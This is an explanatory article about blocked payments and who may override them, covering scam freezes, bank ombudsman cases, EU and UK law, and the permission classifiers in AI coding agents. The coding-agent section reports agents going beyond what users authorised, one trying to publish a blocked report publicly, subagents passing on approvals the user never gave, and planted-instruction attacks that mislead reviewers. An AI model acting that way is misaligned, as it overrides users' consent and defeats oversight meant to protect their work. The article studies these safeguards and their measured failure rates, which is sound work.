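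An order also does not block every way of paying a scammer. It applies to banks, and when the Bill passed, the government had left out cryptocurrency exchanges and e-wallets. The Singapore Police Force reports that scammers posing as officials still collect cash, gold and luxury watches in person.

Parliament extended the Act on 9 September 2026, according to CNA's *Police get powers to order banks, telcos to share info* (2026). The police will be able to have an account disabled for 30 days, with one extension, if they merely suspect that someone will use it for a scam. Goh presented this as a way to act against accounts that scammers depend on, including those of "mules", who let scammers use their accounts. These account holders can appeal too, but Goh expects scammers to coach mules through their appeals, just as they coach victims through a bank's questions.

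Some people have fewer rights when police freeze their accounts than scam victims have under restriction orders. In *Speech by Fadli Fawzi On Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill*, Fawzi (2026), an opposition member of parliament, pointed to an older power in Singapore's criminal procedure law that allows freezes with no maximum period and no appeal. Account holders have to ask a court to release money for food or rent.

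### Whose decision is it?

The main objection to restriction orders is that they are paternalistic, because they stop competent adults from spending their own money in order to protect them. Two opposition members made versions of this argument in the 2025 debate, although both supported the Bill.

In *Speech on Protections from Scams Bill by NCMP Hazel Poa*, Poa (2025) argued that account holders should be able to opt out of the scheme because they own the money. To prevent scammers from exploiting this, she proposed that people opt out in person and attend counselling, and that the choice take effect only after 30 days. She also warned that an order could push someone in a romance scam into despair, and wanted the police to consult a social worker first.

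In *Can the Government Protect People from Themselves?*, Lim (2025) doubted that the police could always tell a scam from a bad decision. Experts get deceived too, and a person who sends money for a lover's hospital bill might be a victim or just generous. He asked whether someone who has seen the evidence and truly wants to go ahead is still being cheated, and whether a freeze might only postpone the payment. He suggested letting people opt out in advance, or give a trusted friend or relative, instead of the police, the power to freeze their transactions.

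Sun replied that orders are temporary and a last resort, and said that once the maximum period has passed "the responsibility must lie with the individual". She had also argued that the losses affect others besides the victim, since relatives and sometimes the state have to support people who have lost their savings. About 90% of respondents to a public consultation backed the proposals, though they may not be typical of the public.

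Another reply is that stopping the transfer would have given someone like Ruth what she wanted, since she agreed to it only because she believed it would keep her money safe. This argument is weaker for people who have heard the evidence and rejected it, and restriction orders are meant for such people. Both victims in Sun's speech eventually accepted that they had been deceived, which suggests that they had insisted because they believed the scammer's story, not because they had a settled wish to give the money away. However, the government chose those two examples, and the police convinced both victims without an order.

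An advance opt-out would respect a choice that someone made with a clear head, but it is hard to know whether the scam had already begun. The woman in the oil-rig case was in contact with the scammer for about two years, so he could easily have waited out a 30-day delay and told her what to say at the counselling session. An opt-out is much more convincing if the person made it years before any suspicious payment. A trusted relative could also help, and would intrude less than the police, but only if the scammer hasn't deceived the relative as well. Mrs Philipp's husband would have been an obvious choice, but the fraudster had persuaded them both.

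## Who can lift a block, and what must the customer be told?

In November 2024 a Halifax customer, Mr K, tried to invest in a small local business run by someone he had known for years. Halifax suspected a scam, blocked the payment and told him to bring ID to a branch. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5568686*, the ombudsman accepts that Mr K spent two and a half hours there proving who he was and explaining the investment. Staff showed him videos about investment scams and asked questions. He told them he had approached the owner himself, that the business was on the public company register, and that he had checked the bank details by phoning a number he already had.

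Mr K says the branch was satisfied, but the payment stayed blocked, even after he spent two hours on the phone with the fraud team. He then paid from an account with another business, which he says took three minutes. A business with weaker checks would also have been quick, so this doesn't prove Halifax wrong. The ombudsman rejected the complaint, citing "a number of red flags" that the published decision doesn't list. Mr K kept the £125 that Halifax had already paid him for mistakenly blocking his online banking.

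### Reaching someone with authority

Escalation means passing a blocked case to a person or team with authority to decide it. Mr K's trip to the branch looked like escalation, but if his account is right, the people who heard his explanation couldn't release the money. Customers can't easily tell whether an employee can decide the case or only collect information for someone else.

At Lloyds, a branch could lift a block. In June 2025 a customer tried to send about £500 to a tradesperson who had worked on his home. Lloyds suspended his account access, restored it when he phoned the next day, and then blocked the payment again when he retried two days later. Restoring his access hadn't changed how Lloyds's system rated the payment. When he called again, the agents couldn't verify him, so they sent him to a branch, which checked his ID, discussed the payment with him and removed every block.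 In *DRN-6031899* the ombudsman found no fault with the blocks.

TSB lost a case that began in February 2023, when someone phoned the bank pretending to be a customer who lived in a care home and tried to send £2,600 to the customer's son. TSB blocked the account. The customer was very ill and didn't get to a branch until December. Staff there accepted his ID but couldn't get through to the fraud department. He says they told him he could leave and they would do the rest, but in fact he had to be present, so the block stayed.

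TSB then told him he had to come back to a branch whatever his health. In March 2024 it admitted this was wrong, but it turned him away again when he phoned. In May, after the ombudsman service stepped in, TSB posted him a security code and he cleared the block by phone, a method TSB had offered at the start. The ombudsman in *DRN-5085336* found the block and its first ten months reasonable, but not how TSB treated him after the branch visit. He awarded £450 plus 8% simple interest on the blocked balance from 20 December to 31 May. On a balance of £10,000, for example, the interest would be about £357.

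Both Mr K and the TSB customer apparently convinced a branch, but the banks had different doubts. TSB only needed to know that it was dealing with the real account holder. The customer proved this in December, but the bank then failed to pass his confirmation from one department to another. Halifax doubted the investment itself, and Mr K's ID couldn't settle that.

### The wrong door

NatWest gave a customer the wrong instructions and the wrong reason. On 8 July 2025 he was abroad and trying to repay a friend who, he said, had lent him about £8,000 in cash for a car. NatWest stopped the payment and questioned him over several calls, two of which cut out. On the last call an agent told him to take ID to a branch. When he said he was out of the country, the agent replied that he would still have to go and that there was nothing more the bank could do. But NatWest also had an online check, and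 later sent him the link. He completed the check, and the bank lifted the block the next day.

NatWest had also told him he had failed its identity checks. The ombudsman listened to the recordings and found that he had passed the initial checks. NatWest still had doubts because some of his answers about the payment sounded hesitant or vague. A customer who is told he has failed an identity check will try to prove who he is, but sending evidence of the loan might have helped more.

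In *DRN-5885237* the ombudsman criticised the wrong advice and the confusion over identity, but thought NatWest's existing offer of £200 was enough. He refused to add compensation for lost earnings or for phone costs of more than £100, because those losses came from a block that he thought reasonable.

Sometimes a bank waits for an outside party, such as the police, before lifting a block. In November 2024 another TSB customer tried to send £700 to a friend who, he said, needed it to travel home. He refused to answer many of the bank's questions, and what he did say resembled a romance scam, so TSB called the police. They missed the appointment at the branch and interviewed him later that day. TSB then refused to lift the restrictions until it received the police report or he spoke to its fraud team. When the ombudsman decided the case, the report still hadn't arrived and the friend had long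 since stopped needing the money.

### What an ombudsman reviews

As with declined card payments, the ombudsmen in these cases judged whether the bank had followed its process and treated the customer fairly. They left the process itself to the bank, including which payments to stop, what to ask and when to involve the police. They looked at the law, the account terms and good industry practice, and asked whether the bank had legitimate concerns and whether its staff gave correct advice.

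An ombudsman can still order a bank to do something for one customer. In *DRN-5385511*, the £700 case, the ombudsman found the block, the questions and the call to the police all fair. But she told TSB to lift any restriction that stopped the man from moving his account to another bank, since he no longer wanted to make the payment. An ombudsman can also decide that a policy worked unfairly in a particular case, as one did when Tesco Bank left a second block on a customer's card.

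Under this standard, a filter can be wrong about a payment without anyone being at fault. In the first section's example, the system flags 400 payments, of which 320 are genuine. If the bank investigates all 400 properly and some of the genuine customers still can't satisfy it, those customers could all complain and lose, because the ombudsman judges the bank on what it reasonably suspected at the time. In the Lloyds case, the ombudsman sympathised with a customer who knew his payment was legitimate, but pointed out that Lloyds "didn't have the first-hand knowledge he did".

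Treating every false alarm as misconduct would be harsh, since no bank could avoid them all. But if they aren't misconduct, the customer bears the consequences of a mistake that neither side could have prevented. A bank that wins nearly all its complaints may still be stopping far too many genuine payments. No ombudsman sees all 400 cases together, so it is up to the bank or its regulator to check.

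### The right to notice and reasons

In the UK, regulation 82 of *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* requires a bank that refuses a payment order to notify the customer at the earliest opportunity, and no later than the deadline for making the payment, normally the end of the next business day. The bank must give its reasons "if possible". If those reasons concern facts, it must also explain how to correct any factual error. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2015/2366* (2015), known as PSD2, has a similar rule in Article 79, *Refusal of payment orders*.

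A bank doesn't have to notify the customer if doing so would be unlawful. For example, a bank that has reported a customer for suspected money laundering can commit an offence by tipping them off. For some low-value cards and prepaid accounts, the contract can remove the duty to notify when it is obvious from the context that a payment has failed. The words "if possible" also leave a bank some room to argue that it can't give a reason.

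Regulation 82 also forbids a bank from refusing an authorised payment that meets all the conditions in the account contract, unless making the payment would be unlawful. But banks write the contract, and it usually lets them stop payments they find suspicious. The ombudsmen in the NatWest, Lloyds and TSB cases all relied on such terms.

The right to correct factual errors could have helped in the Lloyds case. Lloyds told the customer that the company he was paying was listed as dissolved on the public register. He thought Lloyds hadn't checked this properly. If, for example, the bank had confused two companies with similar names, he could have sent the right registration number. The decision doesn't mention regulation 82 or say whether Lloyds offered him a way to challenge the entry. He got his payment through only by going to a branch.

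The EU is close to replacing PSD2's rules with a new regulation. The Council, which represents the member governments, adopted its position on 29 October by 27 votes to 0, according to *Two EU sites, two clocks* by the payments writer Berryman (2026). *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (The Portugal Brief, 2026) reports that Parliament has scheduled its final vote for 14 December and that the rules would apply 21 months after the regulation enters into force. They would probably start to apply in autumn 2028.

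The regulation would give customers control over one kind of block, the spending limit. They could set their own limits, which the bank couldn't change by itself. A customer could raise a limit by app or phone without having to persuade a bank employee, but the increase would take effect after four hours by default. She could shorten or switch off this delay, though that change would also be delayed. A scammer who talked her into raising the limit would therefore have to keep her convinced for four hours.

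### Do explanations help criminals?

Banks say little about their suspicions because the person asking may be a criminal. NatWest argued that it couldn't risk revealing much until it was certain it was speaking to its customer. In the TSB care-home case, the caller really was an impersonator, and the employee offered to get the payment "unblocked" without letting him know that the bank had noticed. The ombudsman thought this made sense. If TSB had explained how it detected him, he could have prepared better for the next call.

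This reason for secrecy mostly disappears once the bank has verified the customer, but a scammer may still be coaching her. If the bank tells a deceived customer that it is worried because she has never paid this person before, the scammer can give her a story to explain the payment. So the bank has good reason to keep its scoring thresholds secret, and sometimes also which of her answers raised its suspicions.

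Other information is much less useful to a criminal. A thief who hears that an online identity check exists would still have to pass it, so NatWest could have told its customer about the check on the first day. The bank told him that he had failed checks he had in fact passed. That might have put off an impersonator, but it misled the real customer about what he needed to prove.

Lloyds did give its reason, and there seems to be little harm in that. A fraudster could respond by using a company that is still registered, but he could already have worked that out from the public register. If the tradesperson had been a fraud, the customer would have had a specific warning he could check. Lloyds also suggested that he pay by card, which would have given him more protection in a dispute. He tried another transfer instead and was blocked again, but he knew what the bank was worried about.

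A bank can also keep its reasons from the customer while showing them to someone independent. The ombudsman in Mr K's case was satisfied that Halifax's concerns were genuine. But Mr K couldn't tell from the decision which red flags counted against him, so he had no chance to correct any that were mistaken.

### The right to a human decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that are based "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with her, if she has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises it. In the first two cases she can demand human intervention, give her side and contest the decision. In the third, the authorising law must contain suitable safeguards. The GDPR's preamble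 gives fraud prevention as an example of a purpose for which a law might authorise such decisions.

Guidance from Europe's data protection authorities says the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, so talking to a branch employee who can't release the payment wouldn't be enough. But Article 22 guarantees a review, not a particular result. Mr K spent more than four hours dealing with people, including the fraud team, so a right to human intervention would probably have added little.

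The right would help most when a customer deals only with software, as in many card declines. But a single refused purchase may not affect her enough to qualify, especially if she has another card. A long block on her main account is much more likely to qualify. In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the national version of Article 22. The Act allows more automated decisions but keeps people's rights to be told about them, to get human intervention and to challenge them.

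In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A woman whose loan application had failed had asked SCHUFA, a German credit agency, about her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. If the court had accepted this argument, the lender could have said that it didn't know how the score worked, and the agency could have said that it hadn't refused anyone.

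Card fraud scores work similarly, since a network such as Visa may calculate the score and an issuer may act on it. But the ruling was about credit, so applying it to fraud is only an inference. The customer would still have to show that the refusal affected her significantly.

In February 2025, in a case about an Austrian mobile phone contract, the same court ruled that a person subject to an automated decision can ask for a clear explanation of how the company used her data to reach it. If the company says this would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much she may see. This is a formal version of the independent check that Mr K's ombudsman provided.

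### The power to override in the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that human overseers can disregard, override or reverse the output. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The power to override a decision belongs to those people, so a customer can't use Article 14 to cancel one herself.

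It also covers few of the systems discussed here. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing whether a person is creditworthy but excludes systems used to detect financial fraud. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, explain how to distinguish the two.

| System | High-risk? |
|---|---|
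| Scores applicants for a mortgage | Yes |
| Scores applicants for a mortgage, with an employee reviewing each score | Normally yes, because adding a reviewer doesn't change the system's purpose |
| Looks for forged documents in loan applications | No, if detecting fraud is its main purpose |
| Prices life insurance and also looks for fraud | Yes, though a fraud check that is a separate system would not be |
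| Looks for money laundering | No, unless it also assesses creditworthiness |

A filter that only checks card payments or transfers for fraud doesn't assess creditworthiness, and under the guidelines fraud detection systems are generally not high-risk. A bank will therefore need someone who can override the model that scores a mortgage applicant, but the Act won't require this for the model that freezes her account. One reason to treat them differently is that a fraud filter often protects the person it inconveniences. But the TSB customer in the care home went without his money for months and had to borrow from people close to him, which could easily be worse than being refused a loan.

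Even for credit scoring, the duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, partly because the technical standards were late. Most of the standards were still unfinished in October 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). A credit-scoring system that a bank puts into service before December 2027 will be exempt unless its design later changes significantly.

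## How do AI coding agents treat a user's approval?

The user of an AI coding agent often has the authority to approve a blocked action and is already in the conversation when the block happens, whereas a bank customer with a blocked payment has to find someone who can release it. But a classifier decides whether what the user typed authorizes the action it blocked.

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to do software work on the user's computer. To fix a bug, it might read files, edit code, run tests and send the result to a repository, the shared store of the project's code. The model writes the commands and the program runs them. A bad command can delete files, overwrite colleagues' work or publish a password, so the program checks each command first.

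Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked the user before most commands and file edits. Users approved nearly all of these requests, and many found ways to avoid seeing them. By the summer of 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the checks, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In March, the company had introduced a safer alternative called auto mode, in which a second model, the classifier, reviews the agent's actions in the user's place. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August.

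### What the user's words can lift

Most actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code first applies any rules the user or her employer has written to allow, forbid or ask about particular commands. It then lets the agent read files and make most edits inside the project folder. The classifier reviews nearly everything else, including web requests, changes outside the folder and most other commands. Anthropic's configuration guide gives the order in which the classifier applies its own rules.

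| Order | Rule | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hard block | Sending private code or secrets to an outside service | Stops the action whatever the user has said |
| 2 | Soft block | Force-pushing a branch | Stops the action unless one of the next two rules applies |
| 3 | Allowed exception | Installing packages that the project already lists | Lifts a matching soft block |
| 4 | Explicit user intent | "Force-push this branch" | Lifts any soft block that remains |

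A force push replaces the shared version of a branch (one line of work in a project) with the user's own, which can erase colleagues' changes. A user who writes "force-push this branch" has authorised that, but one who writes "clean up the repo" hasn't, even if the agent thinks a force push is the tidiest way to do it.

Anthropic's *Permission modes* says that the user must name the specific thing that makes the action dangerous, which depends on the risk. For example, "You can force-push" doesn't lift the block, because it doesn't say which branch. An approval also covers only one action unless the user makes clear that it applies to later ones.

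| Blocked action | What the user's message has to name |
|---|---|
| Force-pushing a branch | The branch |
| Deleting a folder when the classifier can't tell which one the command refers to | The exact path |
| Publishing material from a sensitive file | Both the file and the destination |
| Putting live personal data, such as an email address, in a bug report | The details and who will receive them |
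| Uploading a change that will send secrets elsewhere when it runs | What the change will do, not just the upload |

A card customer can confirm a payment with a single letter because the bank's text has already identified the payment. A Claude Code user has to write the confirmation herself, and she may not know that it should mention the branch. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* illustrates the purpose of this strictness with an example adapted from the company's incident log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent tried to delete branches from the shared repository, when the user may have meant only the copies on her own machine.

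Even a hard block applies only in auto mode, so the user can get around it by switching modes or running the command herself. An employer who wants a rule that no developer can lift has to write a separate deny rule, which Claude Code applies before the classifier. A soft block isn't enough, because a developer's own exception can override it.

Users can also forbid actions. If a user writes "don't push", the classifier blocks even pushes it would normally allow, until she changes her mind in a later message. If she sets a condition for lifting the limit, the agent can't lift it by deciding that the condition has been met. The classifier finds these limits by rereading the conversation at every check, because Claude Code doesn't store them the way Lithic stores a bypass record. A limit can therefore disappear when Claude Code condenses a long conversation to save space, and presumably so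 can an approval given early in the session.

### What the classifier reads

The classifier receives only the user's messages, the project's instruction file and the agent's commands other than simple lookups. Claude Code removes the agent's own messages and tool output, such as the contents of files and web pages. Anthropic did this to keep any argument by the agent that the user had already approved something, or any instructions planted in a web page, from influencing the classifier.

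The classifier doesn't receive tool output, so most evidence of approval counts only if the user supplies it. If the agent opens a ticket in which a manager has approved a deployment, the user would have to repeat the approval in a message. The same applies to facts about the project. In an example from Anthropic, the agent looks up a repository and finds that it is public, but the classifier receives this information only if the user states it in a message.

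A plain "yes" could also be ambiguous, because the classifier receives the user's answer without the agent's question. If the agent asks whether to force-push the payments branch and the user says "yes", the classifier may be able to infer what she meant from the command it blocked, but she would do better to write out what she is approving.

Anthropic has since given the classifier some extra facts. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks whether any exists and tells the classifier. These descriptions also cover only the checks that Claude Code itself sends. In many sessions, Anthropic's servers now do the review as part of the request to the main model.

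Anthropic also tested the classifier with other combinations of inputs. Adding the agent's messages and tool output made it worse at catching overeager actions, in which the agent goes beyond what the user authorised in order to finish the task. The version that received only the commands, without the user's messages, missed the fewest dangerous actions. But it blocked things that users had plainly asked for, so Anthropic kept the user's messages. The company published no figures for this comparison.

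### How often it misjudges consent

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. Anything it flags goes to a second stage, which reasons about the case before deciding. Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026.

| Error | Cases tested | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, from employees' real use | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
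| Overeager actions missed, from real sessions | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to send data outside missed, invented for the test | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage cut mistaken blocks from about 850 to 40, but it let more dangerous actions through. The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 actions, about nine of which got through, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The 0.4% rate of mistaken blocks is based on far more data but, as with card fraud alerts, a low rate doesn't mean that most blocks are correct. If one action in 1,000 were overeager, 10,000 actions would produce about 8 correct blocks and 40 mistaken ones.

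In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. The user might have asked the agent to clean up a set of proposed changes without mentioning a force push, or might have approved a similar action earlier. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm. The opposite happened to Miss M at NewDay, whose payment didn't go through even though she had clearly confirmed it.

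Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, warned that the classifier might allow risky actions when the user's intent was ambiguous. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted targets or the acceptable risk were not. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions it should have stopped, partly because 93 of the 253 actions tested were edits inside the project folder, which the classifier doesn't review. Among the 160 it did review, it missed 70.3% of the actions it should have stopped and blocked 31.9% of those it should have allowed.

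These tasks were deliberately ambiguous, so the rates don't describe ordinary use, and Anthropic has changed the classifier since April. But the high rate of mistaken blocks matters as much as the misses. When a user is vague, the classifier seems to make both errors often, so making it stricter would block even more of what she wanted.

*Options, Not Clicks* (2026) found a related problem with the limits of earlier consent. The researchers replayed 50 sessions containing 1,435 actions, and auto mode approved all but seven. In one session, the user had given permission for work on one project, and the agent later deleted a folder belonging to another. Their system, ConLeash, tracks what each consent covers and flagged the deletion, while auto mode doesn't track this. However, the researchers were promoting a rival approach, and auto mode's current rules include a soft block on irreversibly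 destroying files that existed before the session.

Auto mode does respond to clear instructions. *Ajar* (2026), a study of how much access various agent defences leave open, put instructions for particular actions in the user's own message, and auto mode allowed all of those actions.

A clear statement of consent also affects the agent's own behaviour, before any classifier acts. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmless chores with the permission checks switched off. One was to tidy a folder that contained some rubbish and the only copy of a set of passwords. In paired tests, Claude Code never overstepped when the request included a paragraph setting out what the user consented to, but it overstepped in 17.1% of tests without that paragraph. The agent's design also mattered. OpenHands, which stops to ask whether it should continue, overstepped in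 0.2–4.5% of runs, depending on the underlying model, compared with 5.4–27.7% for Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI.

Anthropic's later results look better but measure different things. In August it reported that auto mode had blocked 89% of the clearly dangerous commands planted in a study (937 of 1,053). Apollo Research, an AI safety company, also tested the classifier with invented attacks. The classifier missed 12% of these at first, and 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about the user's systems. Neither test focused on vague consent, and Anthropic didn't update the 0.4% or 17% figures.

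### What happens after a block

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude Code gives the agent a reason, usually the name of the rule that applied, and an instruction to look for a safer way to do the task and not to work around the block. In one case at Anthropic, an upload of a report to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked this and prompted the user to decide what to do next.

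If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets ordinary permission prompts again. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the prompted action. At a mistaken-block rate of 0.4%, it would take about 5,000 harmless actions to reach 20 blocks if the mistakes were spread evenly. In practice they probably cluster, because the classifier may block every attempt to send data to a company server that isn't on its list of trusted destinations. The user can fix this by adding the server to the list, which is more useful than approving each attempt.

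Some jobs, such as overnight runs, have no user to return to. In March, Claude Code ended such a run when it reached the limit. Under the current rules, the action is still blocked, but the agent keeps working and may finish with part of the task undone.

Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that about 10% of one customer team's sessions since mid-May included a block. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful without being disruptive. But the figure doesn't separate correct blocks from mistaken ones, and a team with badly configured settings could have the same percentage.

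The user can also respond to a particular block from Claude Code's permissions menu, which lists recently blocked actions. If she selects one and presses R, Claude Code tells the agent that it may retry. The agent then has to issue the command again, much as a card customer has to retry a blocked payment. If her approval can't lift the block, she has to leave auto mode and answer an ordinary permission prompt.

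Some blocked actions never appear in that list. The classifier occasionally produces no verdict, either because a separate safety check rejected its request or because Claude Code couldn't parse its output. Claude Code then blocks the action as a precaution, without notifying the user or listing the action. Anthropic doesn't explain the omission. One likely reason is that the list is for reviewing the classifier's decisions, and in these cases it hasn't made one. The user's approval also wouldn't fix the failed check. A message does appear beneath the command in the conversation, but a user who relies on the list could easily miss it and wonder why the task isn't finished.

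### When one agent instructs another

A coding agent can hand part of its work to another agent, called a subagent. The main agent's instructions then replace the user's message in the subagent's conversation. Suppose the user writes "clean up old branches", and the main agent tells a subagent to delete 14 named branches from the shared repository. Because this instruction names the exact action and its targets, a classifier that had only the subagent's conversation would treat it as explicit user intent, although the user never asked for those deletions.

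Claude Code runs its classifier before a subagent starts, when it can still compare the task with what the user wrote and block the task. It also applies the usual rules to each of the subagent's actions. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews its work before the main agent reads the report, but if it finds a problem, it only adds a warning to the report. The first check matters most because a warning can stop the main agent from relying on bad results but can't restore a deleted branch.

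The classifier also reviews messages that agents send one another while they work, because an agent could otherwise pass on an approval the user never gave. AP2 has a similar weakness when it lets a trusted agent provider sign for a customer.

### How OpenAI's Codex compares

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, normally works in a sandbox that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a second Codex agent, the reviewer, that decides in the user's place whether Codex may go beyond those limits. The reviewer can approve even a high-risk action if the user has given enough authorization, according to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*.

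| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What it reviews | Most actions other than reading files and editing the project | Requests to go beyond the sandbox |
| The agent's own messages | Excluded | Included if the user could see them |
| Tool output | Excluded, with a few exceptions | Included where relevant |
| Limit on blocks | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews in a turn |
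| What happens at the limit | Ordinary prompts return, if a user is present | Codex stops the turn |

Because the Codex reviewer receives more of the conversation, it could take account of a manager's approval in a ticket, or match a "yes" to the question it answered. But misleading text can also reach it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's testers found cases in which the reviewer could be misled into approving commands the user had not approved.

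In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attacks using planted instructions succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But even without auto mode, only 0.09% succeeded against the latest Claude models, so the difference probably comes more from the models than from what each reviewer reads. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

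The Codex reviewer rarely denies the actions it reviews. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate its use inside OpenAI with 10,000 actions, of which 720 needed a review. The reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. In a test with invented overeager actions, the reviewer missed 9.7% of them. That looks better than auto mode's 17% miss rate, but Anthropic tested auto mode on real cases, which may be harder to judge.

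Codex reviews can also fail to produce a decision. If a review takes too long, Codex tells the agent that the delay doesn't prove the action is unsafe. *When Guardian Approval Goes Wrong* (2026), a developer's guide, describes another failure, in which the reviewer finishes without returning a decision. Codex then denies the action and labels it high-risk by default. A user who reads that label may think the reviewer found something dangerous, when it made no assessment.

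To challenge a denial, a Codex user types /approve and picks the action from a list of up to ten. The approval covers one retry of exactly that action, and the retry goes back to the reviewer with a note that the user has approved it. The reviewer can still block the retry if its policy doesn't let users override that type of denial.

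## Do people judge better than the filters they can override?

Claude Code and Codex users can override many blocks. This makes sense if people judge better than the filter, but the results of two experiments seem to conflict on whether they do. In one, people approved most of the dangerous commands that a classifier would have blocked. In the other, doctors could lift a block only with some effort, and the block delayed treatment that patients needed.

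### The 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They knew they were being evaluated in what they understood to be a coding study, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode's classifier.

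| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands, while the classifier stopped 89%. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands the classifier missed. If they had been able to override the classifier and had judged the commands the same way, they would have let through 800 of the 937 it stopped.

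The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous commands appeared, so the testers who reached 50 prompts may have differed from the others, for example by working faster.

The testers had little reason to be careful, since the code wasn't theirs and mistakes had no consequences for them. A developer working on her own project has more reason to be careful and knows which files matter. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the published comparison covers only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The testers also had no warning that anything was wrong with the command, whereas someone who overrides a block knows that the filter flagged it.

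Data from real use point the same way. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and used a model to grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

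### Approving commands and rejecting plans

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported earlier in 2026. This alone doesn't prove they are careless, because a perfectly careful user would approve 99.9% of commands if one in 1,000 were dangerous. The tester study is better evidence because every tester should have refused.

However, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes. A plan describes what the agent intends to do, so users can compare it with what they wanted. The rejection rate suggests that they read plans, but it doesn't show that they are good at spotting danger, because they may reject a plan just to have something changed.

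In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when they surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. When asked why they interrupt an agent, 65% said it had misunderstood the task, 51% said it had changed more than they asked, and only 34% said it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely.

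Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who inspected the exact changes to the code did better on four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands.

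Part of the problem is that some prompts tell users too little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. Even a careful user has little basis for a decision if she sees only the command.

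### A prescription block that worked too well

The medical experiment concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. Strom and Schinnar describe the trial in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (2011). They and their colleagues had published it in the *Archives of Internal Medicine* in 2010.

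The researchers randomly divided nearly 2,000 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals into two groups. For one group, the computer refused an order for either drug if the patient was already taking the other. For the other group, a pharmacist phoned to warn the clinician, as was already the hospital's practice. The computer's block was soft but deliberately inconvenient. Clinicians could lift it by calling the pharmacy or by entering that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular type of pneumonia.

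The block changed behaviour far more than the phone call did. Clinicians gave up 57% of the 194 blocked orders, meaning they didn't reorder the drug within ten minutes. In the phone-call group, they gave up 13.5% of 148 comparable orders. The block's effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined.

But the block also interfered with the treatment of four patients:

- One received the antibiotic three days late.
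- One critically ill patient didn't receive the antibiotic as a preventive treatment.
- Two received warfarin late, one by a day and the other by three days.

The hospital's ethics board stopped the trial early. At first, the board had the opposite concern. It was so sure the block would work that it questioned whether denying it to the other group was ethical. The patients' records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused. Still, about one in 13 of the 52 patients affected by the block had a problem with needed treatment.

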